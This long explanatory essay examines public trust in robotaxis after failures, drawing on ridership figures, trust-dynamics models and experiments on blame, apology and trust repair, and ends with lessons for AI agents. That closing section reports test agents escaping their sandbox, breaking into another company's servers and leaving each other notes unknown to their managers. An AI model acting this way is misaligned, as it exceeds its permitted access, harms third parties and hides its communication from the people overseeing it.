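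Both comparisons also predate the faults of 2026. If someone repeated them, a shrinking premium would be better evidence of lost trust than a falling ride count, because a company can keep its ride count up by cutting prices. The ride count can also hold steady when customers outnumber cars, because the first effect of some people leaving is shorter waits for everyone else.

Waymo has had a reserve of people waiting to ride. In August 2024 its Los Angeles waiting list had more than 150,000 people (Fortune, 2024). In June 2026 it began selling its most frequent riders a membership that lets them "skip the line" (Waymo, 2026), which suggests that cars were still scarce at busy times. On 14 October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it had been admitting riders gradually. Each such opening brings in new riders who can replace any who have left.

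The number of ride requests is closer to a measure of demand. Waymo completed 95.5% of the 3.9 million requests it received in California in the last quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. The remaining 4.5% may understate unmet demand, because someone who opens the app, sees a 20-minute wait and closes it never makes a request.

The most useful data would be weekly requests, prices and waiting times for each city, with separate figures for existing customers. Waymo could then compare San Francisco after the power cut with Los Angeles, which didn't have one. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the public filings leave out where in California the rides took place.

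### People who don't ride

Ride counts don't measure how many people ride. California's 1.5 million robotaxi rides in September could have come from a million occasional customers or 150,000 who rode ten times each. Uber and Lyft together provide about 25 to 27 million trips a month in the state, according to Donnelly, so Waymo has around 6% of the combined total. Waymo could double its ridership by appealing to a small, enthusiastic minority while everyone else grew more wary.

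In the surveys, most riders were comfortable with robotaxis and most other people were not. Ridership figures don't measure the views of people who don't ride, so Waymo's ride count would stay the same even if the school-bus incidents turned every parent in Austin who had never used the service against the company.

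## Experiments on how trust falls after a failure

Surveys and ride counts can't separate the effect of a failure from the effects of other events in the same months. Experiments make the cause of a fall in trust much clearer, because the researcher decides when the machine fails and who sees it. They are less realistic, though, because no participant in these studies experienced a failure while riding in a robotaxi. Participants instead ran a simulated factory, searched drone photographs, made forecasts or read about invented crashes.

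### Faults in a simulated juice plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published one of the first attempts to track changes in people's trust in a machine. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray introduced faults that made the plant deliver something other than what the operator had set. Each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*.

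Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapted the equation for pilots, give its coefficients, rounded here:

trust now = 0.57 × trust before − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

"Before" means the previous trial. The terms work as follows:

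- **Trust before** carries over 57% of the last rating, so trust has some inertia.
- **Fault now** is the size of the current fault, coded from 1 (the plant is off by 15%) to 4 (off by 35%). The largest fault takes about three points off trust at once.
- **Fault before** has a plus sign because operators recovered faster from a past fault than the carry-over alone would allow.
- **Performance** is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. Ten extra points add about 0.6 to trust in the same trial, and the last term takes a little of that back in the next.

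Suppose the plant runs at 80% performance throughout. With no faults, trust in the equation settles at 9.1. The table shows the calculated trust if a fault of size 4 then occurs, either for one trial or permanently.

| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault stays |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Fault begins | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| One trial later | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 5.4 |
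| Three trials later | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 5.0 |

After a single fault, most of the loss of trust happens immediately, and trust then recovers within a few trials. When a fault persists, trust stays low but falls by less with each further trial. Operators seem to have got used to the machine's predictable faults.

Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding trials from before the previous one did not improve the equation's fit. Earlier trials still affect its predictions through the previous trust rating, which reflects everything before it.

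Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that it applies only to this one experiment. It can also give impossible values, such as a trust of 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10 when performance is 100% and there are no faults. And it has no term for what anyone says about a fault, so it can't distinguish a fault that recurs from one that recurs after the company has announced a fix. Waymo's situation changed in this way between May and November 2026.

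In Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which was based on the same simulated plant, operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it. Their trust, confidence in their own manual control, and individual biases accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. Robotaxi passengers can't switch to manual control, so the closest they can come is to watch the road anxiously and book another kind of taxi next time.

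### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that keeps trust between 0 and 1. It treats trust as the result of two running counts, one of good experiences and one of bad. Together the counts define a beta distribution, a standard probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the model's prediction is the mean of that curve:

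trust = good count ÷ (good count + bad count)

Each success adds a fixed amount to the good count, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to the bad count. Both counts start above zero to represent the attitude a person starts with.

A hypothetical rider starts with a good count of 1 and a bad count of 1. Trust is the good count divided by the total, so it begins at 0.5. Each good trip adds 1 to the good count, and each failure adds 10 to the bad count. After 20 good trips, trust is 21/22, or 0.95. One failure then raises the bad count from 1 to 11, and trust drops to 21/32, or 0.66. To bring trust back to 0.95, the good count must also grow elevenfold, from 21 to 231, which takes another 210 good trips.

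After 1,000 good trips, the same failure would lower a rider's trust only from 0.999 to 0.989. If someone has never ridden and the first thing they learn about robotaxis is that one failed, the counts become 1 and 11 and trust falls from 0.5 to 0.08. Ten good trips would restore it to 0.5, but this person isn't taking any, and uneventful trips don't make the news. This may be one reason riders' trust and everyone else's have diverged in the surveys, although the model was built for people who watch a machine work, and nobody has fitted it to people who only read about it in the news.

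The weights also determine where trust ends up. If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at the machine's actual success rate, which is a reasonable description of calibrated trust. If failures count ten times as much, trust settles at 0.91 for a machine that succeeds 99% of the time and at 0.66 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. Giving failures more weight may be justified, because a failed taxi ride can do much more harm than a successful one does good.

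### The weights that real people showed

The tenfold weight is only an illustration. Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while an automatic detector searched the drones' pictures for threats. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation. Failures generally carried more weight than successes.

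Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, ran a similar task with 130 people and published the weights. They sorted participants into three types:

| Type | People | Starting trust | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model | 91 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| "Disbelievers", whose trust stayed low | 25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
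| "Oscillators", whose trust swung widely | 14 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

On average, a failure weighed about 1.6 times as much as a success. The starting counts were also large, about 177 good and 155 bad, so a single event barely changed trust. With these averages, one failure after 20 successes lowers trust from 0.575 to 0.571, and two or three more successes restore it.

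Most participants gave a failure slightly less weight than a success. A failure still lowered their trust about one and a half times as much as a success raised it, because their trust was above 0.5 and had further to fall than to rise. Only the disbelievers resembled the invented rider. They gave a failure 15 times as much weight as a success, and they had hardly any trust to lose.

These figures probably understate how much a robotaxi failure reduces trust. The detector in this experiment was wrong in 30% to 38% of trials, and a practice session had shown participants that it could miss threats and raise false alarms, so another error was no surprise and lost them only a few points in a game. In this model, large starting counts also describe people whose ratings are steady from one trial to the next, so the counts don't simply measure how much experience someone brought to the laboratory.

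The model has two further weaknesses that matter more for robotaxis than for drones. It classes each outcome only as a success or a failure, so scraping a kerb counts the same as dragging a pedestrian. It also ignores how hard the task was, although people take both harm and difficulty into account. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, earlier research found that operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than at a hard one. Any competent driver can stop for a school bus, so failing to stop for one may reduce trust in Waymo more than a mistake at a confusing junction would.

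The model also assumes that the machine's ability never changes. A robotaxi gets new software every few weeks or months, and if an update removes a fault, the failures before it are poor evidence about the car today. A sensible person would then discount them, but only if they believed the company about the update, and the model does not include that belief.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

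Guo and Yang's participants could rely only on the detector or their own eyes, whereas a taxi passenger can choose a human driver instead of a robotaxi. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on choosing between an algorithm and a human. It found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who made larger ones.

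In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each forecast close enough to the truth.

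People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the studies that used this task, and 90% to 97% larger in two studies about airline passenger numbers. But in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model's do better.

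Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.5. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. This asymmetry is the strongest part of the evidence because it appeared in two tasks, with more than 2,000 people and real money at stake.

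However, little money was at stake. Choosing the worse forecaster cost the average participant in the first study about 40 cents. Participants also chose only once, so the experiments couldn't show whether the drop in trust they measured would have faded.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Despite the apparent contradiction, this mostly fits with Dietvorst's results, because Logg and her colleagues looked at how people treat an algorithm's advice when they haven't just watched it fail. Dietvorst's participants also started out with more confidence in the model than in themselves, and lost that extra confidence when they saw it make errors. People may therefore begin with high expectations of machines, which a visible mistake then disappoints, rather than with a prejudice against them.

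Logg and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which the kind of task mattered. People preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes. It's hard to say whether a taxi ride is a similar task, because comfort is partly a matter of taste but braking distance is a technical matter.

Trust in an algorithm also depends on who the human alternative is. In one of Dietvorst's studies, participants chose between the model and another person. Seeing the model err still put them off, but overall they were more willing to bet on it than people choosing between the model and their own judgement. Robotaxi passengers are in a similar position, since they would otherwise have a stranger drive them. On this evidence, algorithm aversion should be weaker among people who usually take taxis than among people who usually drive, though the comparison is between separate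 experiments and none of them involved choosing a ride.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a later paper, reports a way to reduce the effect. In three studies, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This may help explain why robotaxi riders still want manual control after many safe trips. A robotaxi company can't let a passenger adjust the braking, but it can offer a choice of route or a button that makes the car pull over. It is unclear whether these options would keep customers after a failure, because stopping a car is a much bigger intervention than changing a number on a screen.

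### Who gets the blame for a crash

The forecasting experiments suggest that people are harder on machines than on humans. Some experiments on car crashes point the other way.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most cases, one driver controlled the car while a second monitored it and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

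If only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one, and it made little difference whether it was the human or the machine. This happened when the second driver took over a car that was on a safe course and steered it into the pedestrian. In other cases both were at fault, because the first drove towards the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants then blamed the human more:

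| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1: short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: short description | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: a choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: written as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: news article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The paper warns that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly, but the last row supports this much less than the first two do. That row reports the largest study, the only one with a nationally representative sample, and the gap in it was real but tiny.

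The 2018 crash in Tempe had the same structure as these cases. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, which fits the pattern, although prosecutors have to follow the law as well as their intuitions.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) similarly found that participants held the driver primarily responsible for the crash, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent it.

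A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to share the blame. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, the machine's score was 48.5 when it only monitored a human driver, 59.5 when it drove and a human monitored it, and 75.6 when it drove alone. In every case, its mistake was failing to swerve. A company that removes the safety driver saves a salary but loses someone who would have drawn some of the public's anger. Remote assistance staff might draw some of it in future crashes, especially if they gave the car bad advice, but none of these experiments included them.

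De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, studied crashes that were somebody else's fault. Participants held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver in the same position. They focused on the self-driving car and imagined what it could have done to avoid the crash. The Cruise crash of October 2023 also began with someone else's fault, but it can't be used to confirm the finding because the robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian.

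These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Awad's participants divided blame between a human and a machine in the same car, where the human is the more natural target. People are used to asking what a driver should have done, and they may be unsure whether software can be guilty of anything. De Freitas and colleagues compared two versions of one crash, one with a self-driving car and the other with a human driver. The self-driving car has no human driver to share the blame, and it stands out because it is unusual.

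Awad and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake when each acts alone. If so, a robotaxi company may face its most distinctive problem in crashes it didn't cause. This matters because other drivers cause many of the crashes its cars are in.

The crashes in these experiments were all imaginary. Awad and colleagues argue that this matters less when people judge strangers than when they predict their own behaviour, because the studies that found large gaps between imagined and real responses mostly concerned what people would do themselves. But they accept that news of a real crash comes with upsetting details and other people's opinions. Blame also differs from distrust, since someone can hold a company fully liable for a freak accident and still ride in its cars the next day.

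### Whether distrust spreads to other systems

A failure by one company could reduce trust in the others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this idea with AI systems that governments use, for example to allocate benefits. People who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another to fail too, and they generalised less from one human official to another. The paper attributes this difference to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

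The belief that one robotaxi's failure predicts failures in others is correct for cars in the same fleet, which share their software, but unreliable for another company's cars, which have different sensors, code and safety procedures. China's regulators still reportedly froze permits for every operator after one company's outage.

In an older experiment, distrust spread much less widely. Muir and Moray (1996) also used a simulated plant, and found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust in one function of a component spread to that component's other functions, but not to a separate component in the same plant.

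The most likely reason for the difference is that Muir and Moray's operators worked with each component directly and could see that the components that had not failed were still working, while Longoni's participants had only a description and a category to go on. If that is right, a Tesla crash should barely affect how much a Waymo customer with a hundred trips trusts Waymo, while someone who has never ridden in either would not distinguish between the two companies and would trust both less.

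A researcher could test fairly cheaply whether a failure at Cruise lowers trust in Waymo. One group would read about a Cruise failure, another about the same failure by a human taxi driver, and a third about something unrelated. All three would then rate their trust in Waymo, and the researcher would analyse riders and non-riders separately. To make the results useful to the companies, the researcher should ask again a month later, because the companies would lose few customers over a drop in trust that lasted an afternoon.

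## Experiments on repairing trust after a failure

In Lee and Moray's simulated plant, trust recovered within a few trials once the faults stopped. A robotaxi company can seldom wait that long, because riders and regulators have to make decisions about its cars before they have seen much fault-free driving. Meanwhile, it has to decide what to say, if anything. Researchers first tested how different responses affect trust in people accused of wrongdoing, and later in machines.

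### Apology or denial

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview and asked them to act as the manager hiring a senior tax accountant. In the film, a recruiter tells the candidate that, according to her references, she once filed a return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a competence violation), and in another she did it on purpose (an integrity violation). She then either apologises, accepting responsibility and saying it won't happen again, or denies everything and blames office politics.

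Another experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that she was guilty or innocent. The table shows the students' average willingness to hire her on a scale of 1 to 7. The scores before and just after the accusation come from a separate pilot study of 71 students.

| Accusation | Before | Just after | Apology | Denial | Apology, then found guilty | Denial, then found guilty |
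|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Integrity | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When nobody knew whether the candidate was guilty, an apology worked better than a denial if the accusation concerned her competence, and a denial worked better if it concerned her integrity. The difference between the two responses was modest for willingness to hire her, at about 0.2 standard deviations for the competence accusation and 0.6 for the integrity accusation. It was much larger for ratings of her integrity, at about 0.9 and 1.3. Neither response restored willingness to hire her to its original level.

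Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. One mistake is weak evidence of incompetence because good accountants sometimes make mistakes, but people treat one fraud as strong evidence of dishonesty because they assume that only dishonest accountants cheat. An apology confirms guilt and signals an intention to change. It can help after a mistake, when confirming guilt does little damage and the signal is worth having. Confirming a fraud does great damage, and few people believe that the accountant intends to change.

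This reasoning is weaker for software, which tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions recur. One failure is therefore stronger evidence about a robotaxi fleet than one bad tax return is about an accountant, so the operator needs to fix the fault as well as apologize.

Denial lost its advantage when the board found the candidate guilty. Students were then less willing to hire her if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised, by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. The paper reports that denial still worked better than apology for integrity accusations after the ruling, but that result averages candidates found guilty with those found innocent. Among those found guilty, integrity ratings were almost the same after denial (2.72) as after apology (2.63), and willingness to hire was much lower after denial.

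On the hiring scores for an integrity violation, denial gains a guilty person 0.88 points if the truth stays hidden and loses them 1.25 if it comes out, so lying helps on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 41%. That threshold is rough because the figures combine two experiments with different participants. A robotaxi company's chance of exposure is probably well above 41%, because its cars film almost everything they do and regulators can ask for the footage.

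The near-identical integrity ratings are still worrying. Students already thought someone who confessed to fraud was dishonest, and they thought no worse of someone who had also lied about it. Kim and colleagues concluded that managers may need to create stronger incentives for honesty. The law provides some of these incentives for robotaxi companies, as Cruise's fines showed.

### Shifting the blame and saying nothing

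An apology can accept all the blame or pass some of it on. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, tested both kinds on 189 students, again with filmed scenarios. Accepting the blame was somewhat effective after a competence violation, but pointing to an outside cause, such as pressure from a boss, was more effective after an integrity violation. The paper suggests that guilt for an integrity violation is so damaging that any mitigating response may be worth trying, even one people are likely to doubt.

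Silence repairs trust poorly in both situations. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. Declining to comment combines the weakness of an apology, which doesn't contest guilt, with the weakness of a denial, which shows no intention to improve. Saying nothing on a lawyer's advice may protect a company in court, but these results suggest that its customers will react badly.

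All of these experiments involved individuals, and companies may differ. According to Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, specialists in crisis communication have generally considered apology the best way to restore a company's image, while experiments on trust between individuals have repeatedly found that denial works better after an integrity violation. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an organisation's apology for an ethical failure both helped and harmed trust. It helped because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but it also did harm that those responses did not, presumably because it confirmed that the organisation was responsible.

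### When the machine apologises

De Visser, Pak and Shaw proposed a framework for trust repair by machines in 2018. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) adopts its central definition, in which a violation is any act by an autonomous system, intentional or not, that reduces someone's trust, and trust repair is the system's response aimed at raising it. This fits a robot that can speak for itself better than a robotaxi, because the company usually responds on the robotaxi's behalf. The definition also doesn't address whether the system deserves the trust it regains.

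When a robot tries to repair trust can matter as much as what it says. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had 319 people use their computers to follow a guide robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot took either a direct route or a pointless detour. Then a fire alarm went off, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while an ordinary exit sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of those it had led on a detour.

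Some of the robots that had taken the detour then used a speech bubble to try to repair trust. An apology or a promise to be a better guide "next time" had no significant effect when the robot displayed it on arrival at the meeting room. When the robot apologised during the emergency, or promised to do better "this time", people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had never made a mistake. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is less convincing because people may not need the robot's guidance again.

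The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the effects of early and late apologies did not differ significantly. Each group that saw a message had only 25 to 41 people. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who couldn't correctly identify what the robot had told them, so the results describe people who were paying attention, whereas many of a robotaxi company's customers will never read its apology.

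A follow-up, *When should a robot apologize?*, again found that delayed repair worked better. But it also found that attention strongly influenced whether people followed the robot, and that without an emergency their choices looked close to random.

For riders, the equivalent moment would be when they open the app to book a trip. The same advice would be wrong for regulators, because a robotaxi company that waited until its next permit application to explain a crash would break its reporting duties and risk a suspension like Cruise's.

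Kohn and colleagues tested trust repair by self-driving vehicles, so their work is the closest to robotaxis. According to Hiruta and Nakagawa's (2022) summary, some apologies worked better than other strategies. This fits the research on people, since most driving errors look like competence violations. It also implies that other apologies did not work better, so a company can't rely on just any apology.

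### Repeated failures

Most of these experiments include a single failure, but the DMV and NHTSA acted against Waymo over faults that recurred. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded to its mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored trust. In a University of Michigan press release about the study, Esterwood said that a robot may be able to do better after a mistake but never get the chance. Waymo has this problem on California's freeways, where the DMV has banned its driverless cars.

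*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests another explanation for the result, which is that the next mistake may have come before a trust repair had time to work. Waymo had months between some of its failures, which gave its trust repairs more time to work, but also gave the company more time to find the faults.

Promises are risky when a failure might happen again. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures, a robot that promised to do better and then failed lost significantly more trust than one that had only apologised in general terms. This is another reason for Waymo to claim less when it announces a fix.

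In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had a real robot arm solve six puzzles with each of 54 participants. The arm failed during three of the six puzzles. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper fully and carried on as if it were holding the piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, and others saw three different ones.

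In the robot arm experiment, trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure recurred. This seems to contradict the reaction to Waymo, whose repeated faults made regulators stricter. The difference may be that Waymo had announced fixes, whereas no one had promised that the arm would stop failing. A familiar fault is also easier to work around, and the failures in the experiment couldn't hurt anyone.

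Participants also rated the arm higher when it acknowledged a failure. In one condition, it named its error, apologised, and corrected the error if it was a wrong placement or a failed grip. In another, it only apologised that something "might have gone wrong" and asked the participant to fix any problem. Participants still rated the arm higher after this vague admission than when it carried on without acknowledging the failure, so the benefit didn't come only from the arm correcting its error.

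### Which responses hold up

Trust repair has a small effect overall. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, which compared each response with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the average effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Robinette's late apologies and promises had a far larger effect, perhaps because participants had to choose within seconds of reading them, or because small groups sometimes produce large differences by chance.

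Some results look better than that average. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a failed delivery reduced trust from 76.5 to 57.0, and a sad face with an apology raised it to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In another task, the same display recovered 38%. Before-and-after scores like these don't measure how much trust would have returned without the apology, so a comparison with no repair is needed.

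*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that trust in a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity recovered when the partner explained a violation as an error, but only trust in its ability recovered when the partner explained it as a deliberate choice. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

A robotaxi failure can involve both an error and a deliberate choice. Cruise's car located the pedestrian incorrectly, but Cruise had also chosen to make its cars pull over after a side impact. An honest explanation of that crash has to include the choice, and this evidence suggests it would repair less trust than blaming only the sensors.

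In an experiment by Bai and Chen, described in *When Robots Say No*, the most effective explanation for a robot's failure blamed external factors, and the least effective admitted a lack of integrity. This gives companies a reason to choose the explanation that sounds best. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake but struggled to agree on what kind of apology suited an unfamiliar failure, such as a made-up fact.

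The evidence on denial is mixed. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denial, a promise and a justification all worked as ways for a robot to repair trust in a game. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, after both competence and integrity violations. The two results may be compatible, since people can feel uncomfortable with a robot and still cooperate with it. Neither is a good reason for a robotaxi company to deny a failure, because its cars record what happened.

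Actions look more promising than words, though fewer experiments have compared the two directly. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective response to a robot's repeated violations. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

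An organisation can also make structural changes to its staff, rules or oversight. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that such changes, like extensive apologies and compensation, work by persuading the victim that the cause of the violation is unlikely to recur. If that is right, a company's best response is whatever most reduces the chance of another failure in a way other people can see.

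### When an apology works too well

A successful apology can make people rely too much on a machine. Apologising did not make Robinette's robot any better at finding its way, yet people then followed it about as readily as a robot that had never made a mistake. A third message, "This exit is closer", also persuaded people to follow the robot without checking, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. The robot did lead to a real exit, so nobody in the simulation was harmed, but a less reliable robot could have used the same words.

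Suppose a rider believes that a robotaxi handles roadworks correctly 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. A failure lowers the rider's estimate to the correct 95%, and an apology then raises it to 98%. By the usual measure, the apology has repaired three-quarters of the lost trust, but it has also made the rider overconfident again.

An apology should raise trust only to the extent that reliable companies are more likely to apologise than unreliable ones. In a made-up example, there is a 50% chance that a company has fixed a fault. If 90% of companies with a fix would apologise, and 80% of those without one would too, an apology should raise that chance only to 53%. If 90% of companies with a fix would pass an independent test, compared with 20% of those without one, a pass should raise the chance from 50% to 82%. A pass is stronger evidence because almost any company can apologise,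 while one with a broken car would find it harder to pass a good test.

Trust can also rise without any repair or improvement. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. Some of that growth may have been justified, because people who learn when a machine fails can plan around its failures. A robotaxi passenger who has had only good trips hasn't had a chance to learn when the car fails.

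Telling people about a system in advance seems to help more than apologising afterwards. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two experiments on highly automated driving. Trust fell after malfunctions but recovered as the drive went on. The second experiment varied how transparent the system was, and trust did not fall after a malfunction in the high-transparency group. These participants may have formed more realistic expectations, so the malfunction gave them less reason to change their minds. That would be good calibration, but steady trust is desirable only if the initial level was about right.

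The machine could also show how confident it is. The robot arm did this crudely by admitting that something might have gone wrong, and people preferred that to no admission. But a confidence display can only be as accurate as the machine's assessment of itself. The software in Cruise's car never recognised that a person was underneath, so a display might well have shown high confidence while the car was dragging her.

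Researchers could test directly whether people's trust matches a machine's reliability by giving participants a reliable machine and an unreliable one, and having both apologise after an error. If people then rely more on both, the apology has only made them less careful. A useful explanation would lead people back to the reliable machine and away from the other.

### The responses beside the robotaxi cases

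The table gives one robotaxi example of each type of response and compares the outcome with what the research would predict. These cases are not experiments, and companies usually combined several responses.

| Response | Instance | What followed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Cruise did not mention the dragging to the DMV | Suspension three weeks later | Yes, though the crash itself also counted against Cruise |
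| Denial or shifting blame | Cruise publicised the other driver's role and said its own car had stopped at once | The dragging became public within days | Yes: evidence disproved the denial |
| Apology or accepting blame | Cruise published its lawyers' findings and later admitted filing a false report | Prosecutors gave it credit, but its California driverless permits never returned | Partly: accepting blame repairs little after an integrity violation, but General Motors also cited costs |
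| Explanation | Waymo explained why its cars had stopped in the San Francisco power cut | California ridership recovered in January | Possibly, but riders might have returned anyway |
| Promise of a fix | Waymo reported a software remedy for passing school buses | More violations, then a recall query | Yes: a broken promise is worse than none |
| Compensation | Apollo Go offered a refund to a passenger stranded in Wuhan | Nothing is known about the passenger's later trust | Unclear |
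| Demonstrated improvement | Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can handle freeway hazards | The ban remains in force | Too early to judge |

Baidu gave the public no explanation for the Wuhan outage. The laboratory evidence suggests this silence should have hurt the company, yet its cars were carrying passengers in Wuhan again about four months later. Their return doesn't show that silence worked, because outsiders don't know what Baidu told officials in private, and nobody measured the trust of Wuhan's residents.

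Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, analysed Cruise's posts on X after a high-profile accident and the comments they attracted. Positive sentiment coincided with messages that suited the stage of the crisis and the amount of responsibility that people assigned to Cruise. The messages may have improved sentiment, but it may also have changed for other reasons. People who comment on a robotaxi company's posts are also not typical of the public, and their approval did not get Cruise's permits back.

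The experiments differ from the robotaxi cases most in how long people have to judge and what they can find out. Participants assess one machine, or one stranger on film, for a few minutes and mostly cannot check what they are told. Regulators deal with a company for years, and can compare its statement with the video, require test results and refuse permission until the results arrive.

Responses that work only because nobody checks them, such as the false claim about the closer exit, should therefore work much less well on a regulator than on a participant. The accountancy board was the closest equivalent to a regulator in these experiments, and its ruling removed the benefit of denial for the guilty candidate. But the students couldn't question her, whereas the DMV could question Cruise.

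## Which lessons carry over to general AI agents

The DMV could question Cruise because Cruise needed its permit. Companies that build AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves) mostly don't need anyone's permission. Agents also differ from robotaxis in other ways, so some of the robotaxi lessons apply to them better than others.

### How agents differ from robotaxis

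A robotaxi keeps to its operational design domain and seeks a minimal risk condition when it can't continue. An agent that writes software or books travel has no such natural limits, because its tasks can lead almost anywhere on the internet. During tests, developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep them away from other systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into another company's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened partly because the agents rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks. OpenAI says agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken, and it is changing their training to reward this. Robotaxis already do roughly the same when they request remote assistance or stop at the kerb.

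Robotaxi companies can at least count miles. Agents have no agreed unit, since one task may take a few seconds and another several days.

Developers do not need an equivalent of the DMV's permits for robotaxis to test or deploy a new agent, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Agents' failures are also harder to see than the Cruise crash, which left blood on the street. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server in May, but the managers who dealt with an outage on that server in July didn't know the agents were using it to communicate.

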